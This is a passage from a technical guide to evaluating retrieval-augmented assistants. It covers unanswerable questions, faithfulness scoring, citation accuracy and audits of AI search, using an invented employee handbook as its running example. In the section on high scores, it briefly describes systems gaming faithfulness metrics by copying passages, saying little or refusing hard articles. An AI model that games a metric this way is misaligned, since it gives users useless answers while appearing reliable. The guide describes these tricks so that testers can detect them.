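Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, extend this approach to questions that need several facts, which they call CRUMQs. Their software works in five steps:

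1. It extracts topics from a set of user requests and the documents relevant to them.
2. It collects recent outside articles on each topic.
3. It groups two to six passages, at least one of them from outside, and a model writes questions that draw on the whole group.
4. It retrieves the ten closest passages from the original collection, and a model checks that they can't answer the question.
5. It removes questions that need fewer or more steps than intended, or that score poorly on quality.

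If only some of the passages a question draws on are in the collection, the question is partly unanswerable. For example, an employee might ask how much they would receive in total from the employer's parental pay and a new state benefit, when the handbook covers only the employer's part. The tester then has to decide whether to expect a partial answer or a refusal.

News articles won't contain questions about one employer's rules, so ELOQ suits the handbook better. Sharma and colleagues' method, which makes one change to an answerable question, also suits it better. For example, "How many days of leave do full-time staff get?" could become "How many days of leave do contractors get?" The two questions are nearly identical, so a system can't use style to tell which one is answerable. The software also grades the severity of each change, an idea from RefusalBench, a benchmark of when models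 refuse.

### Checking the whole collection

ELOQ checks a question only against the document it came from. Suppose it uses the handbook's leave chapter to write "Do I build up annual leave while on parental leave?" The leave chapter doesn't mention this, but the parental leave chapter might. If it does, and the tester has labeled the question unanswerable, an assistant that answers correctly from that chapter will lose a point.

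Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment*, audited a system that answers from World Bank documents. To check that 624 ELOQ questions had no answer in the collection, they ran each question through three semantic searches of all the documents, and a model judged whether the top ten passages from each search held the answer. The model found no answer in any of the searches for only 496 questions, so up to a fifth of the original set may have had an answer in another document. Any one search alone would have kept at least 542. A person then read 30 of the 496 and judged that two still didn't belong in the set.

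The check can't rule out a question based on a passage that the search misses, so using different kinds of search helps. Sharma and colleagues have one model confirm the intended defect while another tries to resolve the question from the collection, and they keep the question only if the second model fails. The handbook is small enough for a model to check each question against every passage without relying on search.

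Answerable questions have a similar weakness, since a document missing from the answer key may also contain the answer. To find such documents, Sun and colleagues pooled the results of a keyword search, a semantic search and an agent that browsed the files. Three model judges then classified each document as required, valid or invalid. Without this step, a retriever that found an equally good unlisted document would score zero for recall.

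### Checking a sample and freezing the set

People should then read a sample of the questions with their passages and labels, checking that each question makes sense to someone who hasn't seen the passage and that the label and reference answer are right. In the World Bank audit, only 136 of 414 Ragas questions passed a filter for such faults. Some of the rejected questions referred to "the project" without naming it, and others joined two unrelated subjects.

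For ELOQ, two annotators read each of 216 questions, and two more people settled disagreements. The automatic labels were right 94.9% of the time. In UAEval4RAG, three authors reviewed 100 requests for each of two collections, and 92% matched their type. If 5% of a test's labels are wrong, a perfect system will score about 95%, and a two-point difference between systems may come from label errors.

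After making corrections, the tester should freeze the questions, the labels and a copy of the documents, because a change to the handbook could make an unanswerable question answerable. People will still find mistakes after that. Sun and colleagues score every system against the answer key from the first release and save corrections for later versions, so that results within a version stay comparable.

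### Fixed-context and end-to-end tests

In a fixed-context test, every model receives the same passages, so differences in the answers come from the models or their prompts. ELOQ supplies the source document directly, and Cattan and colleagues supply saved search results. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* gives each model five irrelevant documents, which simulates a failed search and shows how often the model makes up an answer. Fixed-context tests are useful for choosing between models, but they can't detect faults in the retriever.

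An end-to-end test sends the question through the whole system. It is the right test before a launch because it shows what users would receive, but when an answer is wrong, the tester can't tell which stage failed. One way to find out is to change one part at a time. When Peng, Choubey and colleagues kept the retriever and model the same and changed only the prompt, the share of acceptable responses to unanswerable requests rose from 53.2% to 84.3% on one collection, with almost no change in accuracy on answerable questions. They also tried 27 combinations of search components and found that none was best on every collection, so the employer can't rely on results from other people's documents.

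Another remedy is to repeat a failed question with fixed passages. If the assistant gets the question about seven unused days wrong, the tester can give it passages 41 and 43 and ask again. If it now answers 30, the search was at fault. If it is still wrong, the problem is in the model or its prompt. The tester can also supply only passages 44 and 112, on booking leave and sick leave, to see whether the assistant declines to answer.

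This diagnosis requires knowing which passages hold the answer, so *RECTIFY* (2026) uses 30 short documents about fictional companies. Because the researchers know which documents are relevant to each question and what the documents leave out, they can tell whether the search failed, the evidence was missing, the system used the evidence poorly or it correctly refused to answer.

The right response can also differ between the system and the model inside it. The handbook answers the question about unused days, but if the retriever returns only passages 44 and 112, the model does not have enough information and should decline. The system has still failed, because the answer was in the handbook. The frozen label records what the collection contains, so the tester has to judge for each run whether the retrieved passages are sufficient.

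### Contamination

A test question is contaminated if the model's training data included the answer. Testers usually check for this with a closed-book run, in which the model answers every question without documents and the tester marks those it gets right.

Liu and colleagues found signs of this problem in questions that were supposed to be unanswerable. In systems that had only the original collection, GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 12–19% of the CRUMQs and 26–39% of the UAEval4RAG questions. The paper attributes these answers to knowledge from training, though the checks may have missed some answers in the collection.

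A closed-book run tests a model's memory only if the questions don't reveal their answers. In the World Bank audit, GPT-5 answered 67.3% of 110 questions correctly without documents, but each question opened by stating the relevant fact, so the score isn't good evidence that the model had memorized the answers.

Recent documents reduce contamination for a while. ELOQ used news from January to September 2024, after the training cutoff of most of the models it tested, but newer models may have seen those articles. Invented documents can also end up in training data once they are public. A private handbook is safer, but a model can still guess common figures, such as five days of carried-over leave.

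Altering facts can expose such guesses. In a test copy of the handbook, the tester changes the carry-over limit from five days to four. An assistant that relies on the text will answer four, while one that guesses will probably still answer five. The tester has to change every document that mentions the limit, or the question will instead test how the assistant handles conflicting documents.

### How many questions

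For an error rate *p* measured on *n* questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the assistant gets 20 of 200 questions wrong, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200) ≈ 0.042, or about 4 percentage points. The true error rate is plausibly between 6% and 14%.

Those 200 questions include only 25 of each of the eight types. At the same error rate, the margin for a single type is about 12 points, which is too wide to be very useful. The tester should therefore set a count for each type. A count of 100 gives a margin of about 6 points and 200 gives about 4, so a 4-point margin for all eight types takes 1,600 questions. These margins assume the questions are independent. Questions from the same passage tend to fail together, so it is better to spread them across the collection.

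The formula is unreliable when errors are rare. All three systems that Sun and colleagues tested got all 20 absent-information questions right, so the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, which works better with small counts, runs from 84% to 100%, so the true error rate could be as high as 16%.

Including equal numbers of each question type in the test set measures each type fairly but can distort the overall error rate. Suppose the assistant fails on 2% of one-passage questions and 40% of questions about absent information. With equal numbers of each, the overall error rate is 21%. If employees ask nine one-passage questions for every question about absent information, the overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%. A survey of future users can supply the weight for each type, even if a model writes most of the test questions.

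## Measuring whether an answer stays within the retrieved text

As outlined earlier, a tester measures faithfulness by splitting an answer into claims, comparing each with all the retrieved text, and dividing:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{claims that the retrieved text supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

The answer is compared with every passage the model received, including those it doesn't cite, since checking a claim against its own citation is a separate measurement. The rest of the collection is left out because the model never saw it. Facts in the user's question also count as support. For example, if an employee writes that they work full time, the assistant can repeat this without a passage that confirms it.

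### Scoring a handbook answer

An employee asks the invented assistant how much annual leave they get, whether they can carry any over and how to book it. The retriever again returns passage 41 on the leave allowance, passage 44 on booking and passage 112 on sick leave. The assistant replies, "Full-time staff get 25 days of annual leave, which is five working weeks. You can carry over up to five days. Book through the staff portal at least one week ahead."

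| Claim | Retrieved text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff get 25 days of leave | Passage 41 gives 25 days | Supported |
| 25 days is five working weeks | Follows from passage 41 if a working week has five days | Supported by inference |
| Staff can carry over up to five days | Nothing on carrying leave over | Absent, though true |
| Staff book through the portal | Passage 44 names the portal | Supported |
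| Staff must book at least one week ahead | Passage 44 requires two weeks | Contradicted |

Three of the five claims have support, so faithfulness is 0.60. The carry-over claim lowers the score as much as the false claim about the notice period does. The tester should keep the verdict on each claim as well as the ratio, because the two failures need different repairs. The retriever missed passage 43, which contains the carry-over rule. Passage 44 gave the right notice period, but the model misstated it.

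### Choices that change the score

Two testers can score this answer by reasonable-sounding rules and get very different results:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Accept inference | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Accept only what the text states outright | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Fail only contradicted claims | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Treat each sentence as one claim | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Fail the whole answer for any unsupported claim | 0 |

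A rule against inference would also fail the assistant for adding five carried-over days to 25 new ones, even though employees want that kind of help. A handbook test should therefore accept arithmetic and conclusions that combine several passages.

It is harder to decide whether an answer may add common knowledge. FaithBench, a dataset of 750 summaries in which people marked unsupported content, has a separate label, "benign", for content that is absent from the article but agrees with general knowledge. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM judge to grade these summaries, and the judge flagged 34 of the 84 benign ones. Even with human labels, the ranking of the ten models that wrote the summaries depended on which kinds of addition counted as faults. For the handbook, a workable rule is to accept what any adult knows,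 such as the length of a working week, and to require a supporting passage for anything the employer decides.

Testers should count contradicted claims separately from absent ones, which in this example means reporting one claim in five as contradicted and one in five as absent. Failing only the contradictions is too lenient, as the biomedical comparison described earlier showed. RAGChecker, an open-source toolkit from 2024, instead divides unsupported claims into correct ones ("self-knowledge") and incorrect ones ("hallucination"), which it can do because it also splits the reference answer into claims. If the reference answer includes the carry-over rule, that claim counts as self-knowledge and the one-week notice period as hallucination.

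The size of each claim affects the score, because splitting a supported claim into smaller ones raises the proportion of claims that are supported. If the software splits the first claim into "full-time staff get annual leave" and "the allowance is 25 days", the score rises from 3/5 (0.60) to 4/6 (0.67), even though the answer hasn't changed. A tester comparing systems should therefore use the same model and prompt to split every system's answers.

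The rate per answer, meaning the share of answers in which every claim is supported, can differ between systems with the same rate per claim. Suppose two systems each give ten answers of five claims, and each makes ten unsupported claims in all, for a faithfulness of 0.80. If the first system makes all ten in two answers, 80% of its answers pass, whereas if the second makes one in every answer, none pass. Long answers also fail more often. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of support, an answer with five claims passes 90% of the time and one with 20 claims passes 67% of the time. The rate per claim is therefore fairer to systems that write long answers, but the rate per answer is the better guide to how often a user meets an error.

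Testers who report the share of supported claims still have to choose between pooling the claims from all answers and averaging the answers' scores. Suppose one answer makes a single unsupported claim and another makes nine supported claims. Pooling gives 0.9, while averaging gives 0.5.

A refusal contains no claims, so a score that divides by the number of claims can't be calculated for it, and refusals need a separate count. Statements such as "the passages don't cover carrying leave over" also need one, because no passage contains them and a scorer may mark them as unsupported even though the assistant was right to make them.

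### Methods for judging claims

Entailment models are fast, need little compute, and return the same result for the same input. They are weaker when the support for a claim is spread across a text. SummaC, an early method, compared single sentences of a summary with single sentences of the document and combined the scores. But the claim that an employee can take 30 days next year is supported only by passages 41 and 43 together.

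Purpose-built checkers are small models trained to find unsupported statements. AlignScore learned from several kinds of text comparison and processes larger blocks of text. MiniCheck learned from unsupported examples that GPT-4 wrote, because human-labelled ones are scarce. These checkers still take little compute to run on every answer, but a tester can't change how they treat common knowledge by rewriting an instruction.

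An LLM judge can follow such an instruction and give a reason for each verdict. The faithfulness metric in the Ragas toolkit uses one prompt to split the answer into statements and another to decide whether the retrieved text supports each statement. However, the result depends heavily on the judge. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge the same 511 responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash. One judge found faults in 31 responses, another in 52 and the third in 71, so the failure rate ranged from 6% to 14%. The judges nearly agreed on how Gemini ranked against two other models. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, even when the judges rank models similarly.

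Other detectors mark the unsupported words without splitting the answer into claims. In the handbook answer, a good one would mark "up to five days" and "one week", which shows a reviewer where to look. Omissions are harder to detect this way. If the assistant wrote "Staff get 25 days" and dropped "full-time", the sentence would mislead part-time staff but contain no wrong word to mark. The share of marked words is also a poor substitute for the faithfulness ratio, since one wrong number can matter more than a long harmless phrase.

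Tamber and colleagues compared purpose-built checkers with LLM judges on four sets of summaries that people had labelled. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of a scorer's accuracy on supported summaries and its accuracy on unsupported ones. Guessing gives 50%. The best result was 77.4%, from GPT-4o reading each summary whole. A version of MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters reached 73.5%, so a tester who has to score thousands of answers loses little accuracy by using it. GPT-4o did worse, at 73.0%, when it judged lists of claims with the Ragas prompt. The prompts differed in other ways, so splitting summaries into claims may not explain the whole gap, but errors do add up across claims. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of supported claims will find a fault in 23% of fully supported answers with five claims. Splitting an answer into claims is still worthwhile when the tester needs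 to know which statement failed.

### RAGTruth and Vectara's leaderboards

RAGTruth is a 2024 collection of model answers in which people marked the words not supported by the source. The answers come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three Llama 2 models, which summarised articles, answered questions from passages and described businesses from structured data. Earlier collections mostly held summaries by models older than ChatGPT, whose errors may be easier to spot. RAGTruth is now too old to measure current models, but developers still use it to train and test faithfulness scorers.

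Vectara, a company that sells retrieval-augmented systems, has published its *Hallucination Leaderboard* since 2023. Each model originally summarised about 1,000 articles with a median length of 217 words. Vectara's detector, HHEM, then scored the summaries, and the share it flagged was the model's "hallucination rate". By August 2025 the top ten models had rates between 0.6% and 1.3%, with Vectara's own model in fifth place. The margin of error for a 1% rate on 1,000 articles is about 0.6 percentage points, so the order within the top ten meant little.

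The detector also had faults, which Tamber and colleagues, most of them at Vectara, documented themselves. They compared its ranking of the ten FaithBench models with the ranking from human labels and found that it put 16 of the 45 pairs of models in the wrong order. This probably overstates the problem, because FaithBench consists of articles on which automatic detectors, including HHEM, had often disagreed.

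The team's replacement, FaithJudge, is an LLM judge that grades a new summary using the article and worked examples. The examples are other models' summaries of the same article, in which people have marked and explained the unsupported parts. FaithJudge put only 6 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order. Its balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best method without such examples.

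People must first label several answers for every source. An employer could do this for a fixed set of handbook questions but not for live traffic. The benefit may also be smaller for handbook questions, since on RAGTruth's question-answering task the labeled examples raised the same judge's balanced accuracy only from 81.6% to 85.4%.

In FaithJudge's ranking, the rate of faulty responses varies widely by task. Among 12 models from early 2025 or before, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the fewest faulty responses on question answering, 1 of 139, and Llama 3.1 8B had the most, 17. When the same two models described businesses from structured data, they had faults in 6 and 77 of 150 responses, respectively. The questions and data were harder than average because the team kept only sources on which at least one older model had failed. The question-answering figures are still the better guide for choosing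 a model for a handbook assistant.

In November 2025 Vectara launched a new leaderboard with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. The prompt forbids inference and the use of outside knowledge. Hallucination rates were much higher than on the old articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest model, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

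This leaderboard uses Vectara's commercial detector, not FaithJudge, which would need labelled summaries of every article. Vectara also sells a tool that corrects unsupported answers, so it gains if customers believe that models often fail. Because the articles are private, developers can't train on them, but outsiders can't check the scores either.

### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the FACTS Grounding benchmark with 1,719 examples and three LLM judges. Each example pairs a document of up to 32,000 tokens with a human-written request for a long response based only on that document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version with the same requests and two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. A judge fails the whole response if any claim that needs support lacks it, or if the response doesn't properly address the request.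 The score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

The same suite tests how well models answer factual questions from memory, and the two abilities don't rise together:

| Model | Grounding in a document | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
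| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

The margins of error are about 2 to 4 points. Gemini 3 Pro recalled far more than its predecessor but stayed within the document less often, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. An employer who moves an assistant to a newer model should therefore measure faithfulness again.

GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with 76.17% as of March 2026, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that follows AI leaderboards. This is the most recent published figure here, and it predates the strongest models of late 2026.

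A score of 70% means that 30% of responses failed, but the share of unsupported claims could be much smaller. Even if 98% of claims had support, responses with 20 claims would pass only about two thirds of the time, as calculated earlier. Some responses also fail for not addressing the request, and the published score doesn't separate these from unsupported ones. That helps explain how Gemini 3 Pro could fail 31% of the time on this test and 13.6% of the time on Vectara's.

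The judges also give reason to doubt the results, because they agreed only moderately with human raters and models tend to favour their own writing. The two judges come from Google and OpenAI, whose models took the top four places. Favouritism can't fully explain the ranking, though, because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were near the bottom.

### High scores from copying or saying little

A system can avoid unsupported claims by pasting in whole passages or by saying almost nothing. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The response "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is fully supported but useless, so their judges disqualify it.

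Vectara limits copying by telling models to keep each summary to at most 20% of the article's length. A model can also keep its hallucination rate low by refusing to summarise difficult articles, since refusals don't count against it. Vectara therefore publishes the share of articles that each model summarised, and its top 25 list includes only models that summarised at least 95%.

These rules stop the most obvious tricks. To measure how much useful information an answer left out, the tester has to list the facts in the retrieved text that the employee needs. Completeness is the share of those facts that the answer gives, the same idea as restricted recall in Trust-Score. For the question about leave, the list has three facts: the 25 days, the portal and the two weeks' notice.

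| Answer | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| The original five-claim answer | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| Only "Full-time staff get 25 days of annual leave" | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| All three passages, copied in full | 100% | 3/3 |
| The three facts, and a note that the passages don't cover carry-over | 3/3 | 3/3 |

Measuring completeness lets the tester catch the one-sentence answer but not the copied passages, which score as well as the best answer on both measures. Given the copied passages, the employee would have to read about sick leave to find the booking rules, and would never learn that the text doesn't answer the carry-over question. To catch this, the tester needs to limit the reply's length or separately rate whether it answers each part of the question directly.

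Systems can differ in which of these errors they make. For the image questions in the FACTS suite, people listed the essential facts for each answer. A response passes only if it covers those facts and contradicts nothing. Gemini 3 Pro passed the coverage check more often than GPT-5 (68.4% to 59.9%), but GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often (64.7% to 57.3%). Their overall scores, 46.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 44.1% for GPT-5, were too close to distinguish the two systems.

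## Measuring whether citations support the claims they are attached to

Faithfulness tests compare a claim with everything the model received. An employee checking an answer will open only the cited passage, so a tester also has to check whether that passage supports the claim. The usual test comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A claim is attributable to a source if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to this source, [claim]."

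In a conversation, a reply's full meaning may depend on earlier turns. In the paper's example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". The claim to check is that George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" was released. A biography that gives his date of birth and the album's release date supports this claim, although the reader has to calculate his age from them.

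Raters first read the reply without the source and decide whether they can understand it. Then they see the source and judge whether it supports everything in the reply. If they saw the source from the start, they might use it to fill gaps in an unclear reply. A reply fails if any detail lacks support or if a missing qualification makes it misleading.

The test, like faithfulness, doesn't depend on whether the source is correct. Rashkin and colleagues leave truth and source quality to separate measurements. A later section covers whether the cited passage influenced the answer, which is also a separate question.

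### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defines two automatic citation scores for a benchmark called ALCE. Citation recall is the share of claims fully supported by their cited passages. The scorer joins all the passages cited for a claim and uses an entailment model to check whether the combined text supports it. A claim with no citation scores zero. Citation precision is the share of citations that are sound.

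Suppose an employee tells the invented handbook assistant, "I work full time and have seven unused days. How many days can I take next year, and how do I book them?" The answer makes four claims with five citations:

| Claim | Cited passages | Supported? | Sound citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff get 25 days of leave | 41 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| You can take 30 days next year | 41 and 43 | Yes, by the two together | 2 of 2 |
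| Book through the staff portal | 44 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| You can exchange the two days you lose for pay | 112 (sick leave) | No | 0 of 1 |

$$\text{recall} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75 \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.80 \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.80}{0.75 + 0.80} \approx 0.77$$

Later papers such as *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) report this F1 as a single measure of citation quality. Citation quality differs from faithfulness. If the assistant had cited passage 43 instead of passage 44 for the booking claim, citation recall would have fallen to 2/4, but faithfulness would have stayed at 3/4 because passage 44 was still in the retrieved text.

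A citation is sound if its claim has full support and the citation isn't superfluous. Write *s* for the claim, *C* for all the passages cited for it, *c* for one of them, and φ for the entailment model's verdict, which is 1 for support and 0 otherwise. The citation *c* is superfluous when

$$\varphi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \varphi(C \setminus \{c\},\, s) = 1$$

In words, a citation is superfluous if its passage doesn't support the claim alone and the other citations still support the claim without it. Passages 41 and 43 establish the figure of 30 days only together, so both citations are sound. If the assistant had also cited passage 112 for the booking claim, that citation would be superfluous and precision would fall to 4/6. Citing a second passage that named the portal would be unnecessary but still sound, because that passage would support the claim alone. Gao and colleagues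 allow such repetition because human writers often cite several sources for an important claim.

The rule handles partial support badly. Suppose the claim is "Book through the portal two weeks ahead", and the assistant cites both passage 44, which supports the whole claim, and a guide to the portal that doesn't mention how far ahead to book. The rule counts the guide as superfluous, although a reader might find it useful. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes the same fault and scores smaller claims within each sentence instead.

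When people checked a sample of ALCE's verdicts, its automatic scorer was right 85.1% of the time on citation recall and 77.6% on citation precision. The scorer overestimated recall more when it was also used to select answers. For one model, citation recall was 75.3% according to the scorer and 74.7% according to people. When the system generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall, the figures were 83.9% and 79.3%. A team that uses a scorer to select answers should grade them with a different one.

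Adding citations after the answer is written also works poorly. Gao and colleagues had a model answer from memory and then attached the closest passage to each statement. On one dataset, correctness was only about 2 points lower than when the prompt included retrieved passages, but citation recall fell from 73.6% to 26.7%.

### Kinds of citation error

A low score doesn't show what went wrong, and the repairs differ, so a tester should record the type of each error.

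| Error | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Dead link | The cited page has since moved | The link fails, but a web archive holds a copy |
| Invented link | The cited page never existed | The link fails and no archive holds a copy |
| Wrong document | A sick-leave page cited for a rule on exchanging annual leave | Compare the topics of the claim and the page |
| Right document, but the claim isn't in it | The booking page cited for a reply deadline it doesn't mention | Check the claim against the page's full text |
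| Partial support | The page gives 25 days to full-time staff, the answer to all staff | Check each part of the claim and keep a "partial" grade |
| Missing citation | A rule with no citation | Decide which sentences need a citation, then look for one |
| Weak source, accurately cited | An old edition of the handbook | Rate the source separately |

Links are the easiest part of a citation to check. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) opened the links in answers from ten systems and looked up the failures in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Depending on the system, 5–18% of all links failed, and 3–13% of all links failed and had no archived copy, which counted as invented. The paper calls its rates of invented links lower bounds, but some of the true rates could be lower because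 a real page that the archive never saved also counts as invented.

A dead link suggests an outdated search index, while an invented one suggests that the model wrote an address it had never visited. Software can catch both before the user sees them. When three models could call a link checker and correct their own answers, the share of confirmed broken links fell below 1%. These corrections make the answers look more trustworthy, but a working link is not evidence that the page supports the claim.

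*OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tests research agents on unsolved biomedical questions, used separate measures for whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. Among 4,649 citations to real papers and trials, an LLM judge found that 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% didn't. The support rate is therefore 84% if partial support counts and 37% if it doesn't. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so it may have underrated some citations whose support was in the body of the paper.

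### Auditing a search engine from outside

An employer can look at what its own retriever returned. Outsiders who test a public search engine see only the answer and its links, so they can measure citation support but not faithfulness, which requires knowing what text the model received.

Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran an early outside test, dated March 2025. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. Fortune (2025) reported that the tools were wrong more than 60% of the time, and eWeek gave error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. More than half of the responses from Gemini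 and Grok 3 had invented or broken links, according to Search Engine Land's *AI search engines often make up citations and answers*. The products have changed since then, and the test measured whether a tool could find the source of an excerpt, which is a different skill from citing pages that support an answer.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, directly tested the claims in AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above its search results. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they sent Google 55,393 trending queries and received 7,583 Overviews. They downloaded the cited pages and used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the Overviews into claims and compare each claim with all the pages its Overview cited.

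| Label | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | A cited page supports it in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No downloaded page mentions it | 7.0% |

The audit counts claims with any of the last three labels as unsupported, and these make up 11.0% of all claims. The typical Overview had support for 93% of its claims, but 58% of Overviews contained at least one unsupported claim.

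The 11.0% combines two kinds of evidence, which a report should present separately. The auditors found text that conflicted with the Overview for the ambiguous and incorrect claims, about 4.1% of the total. For the omitted claims, the other 7.0%, they only failed to find support in the text they could download. They didn't download pages from sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, which supplied 14% of the citations, and 61.8% of the omitted claims came from Overviews that cited at least one such site.

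Xu and colleagues calculate that the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3% if those missing pages supported every omitted or incorrect claim in the Overviews that cited them. Even under that assumption, 5.3% is too low, because an incorrect claim that a missing page supported would become "ambiguous", which still counts as unsupported. Reclassifying only the omitted claims as supported gives about 6.7%.

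A claim can fall into either group because the cited page has changed. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, mainly because temperatures and forecasts had changed by the time the crawler reached the cited weather pages. An auditor should save the cited pages at the same time as the answer.

Two annotators tested both steps of the method. They read 100 Overviews and found that only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the software had missed 273 facts, so about one fact in six never reached the checker. To test the checker, they labelled 100 of its verdicts themselves, 20 for each label, because a random 100 would have included only one or two "ambiguous" verdicts. They agreed with 98 of the 100. The checker's accuracy was 95.6% after weighting each label by how often it occurs.

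All 60 verdicts of ambiguous, incorrect or omitted were right, but with only 20 per label, the true accuracy for any one label could still be as low as 84%. The annotators also worked from the pages that the checker had matched to each claim, so they may have missed support on other pages.

The audit also scored the credibility of the cited websites, using a scale that combines expert and public ratings, and found that a site's credibility was largely independent of whether it supported the claim. A model can misread or add to a reputable page as easily as a poor one. Limiting a system to trusted sources may therefore improve its information without making its citations more accurate, so claims still need checking. In the handbook example, deleting the old edition would prevent the answer of 22 days but not the invented rule about exchanging leave for pay.

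A study of medical questions produced a much lower figure for the same product. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and used a small classifier to compare each statement only with the pages attached to it. The classifier found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements it could check. One unsupported statement in an Overview was advice to the parent of a child with a bumped head to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

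The classifier was too strict. On 100 statements that people had also judged, it recognised 51 of the 67 supported ones (a sensitivity of 0.761) and 30 of the 33 unsupported ones (a specificity of 0.909). A standard formula from medical screening uses these two rates to correct the result:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.471 + 0.909 - 1}{0.761 + 0.909 - 1} \approx 0.567$$

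So about 57% of the cited statements had support, with a wide 95% interval (45% to 69%) because the human sample was small. This figure excludes factual statements with no citation, which made up 20.8% of all statements and would count as failures under ALCE's citation recall. Including them lowers the rate to about 40% (0.567 × 12,175 / (12,175 + 4,996) ≈ 0.40). Missing citations were also more common on high-risk questions, where 17.6% of Overviews cited nothing, compared with 6.4% on low-risk ones.

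In the spring audit, by contrast, 94.8% of claims in the health category had support. One likely reason for the gap is that Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the Overview, while Agnoli and colleagues accepted only the page attached to the statement. The medical questions were also longer and harder than trending searches, and the two teams used different checkers. Neither study separates these causes, so the figures don't show that Overviews got worse between April and September. A tester can learn more by checking each claim against its own citation and then against the other pages cited in the answer. A claim supported only by one of the other pages has a misplaced citation, which is a less serious fault than having no support.

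Agnoli and colleagues also graded the Overviews against criteria written by physicians. The share of supported statements had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the medical advice (0.01), and Overviews without citations scored about as well on accuracy and completeness as those with them. Citation support is still worth measuring because it affects whether readers can verify an answer.

### Research agents that write long reports

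A research agent searches the web many times and writes a long report with citations. The report may contain hundreds of claims, more than most readers will check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes two benchmarks that evaluate the citations in these reports. DeepResearch Bench scores a report's quality and its citation accuracy separately. ReportBench compares cited statements with their sources and checks uncited statements against the web.

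Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran 14 models as research agents and asked three things about each citation: whether the link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. The results for six of the models were:

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
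| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's links generally led to working pages on the right topic, but fewer than half of its citations supported their claims. Newer models weren't always better in this test, as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored below their predecessors. All the models tested are older than the strongest ones of late 2026.

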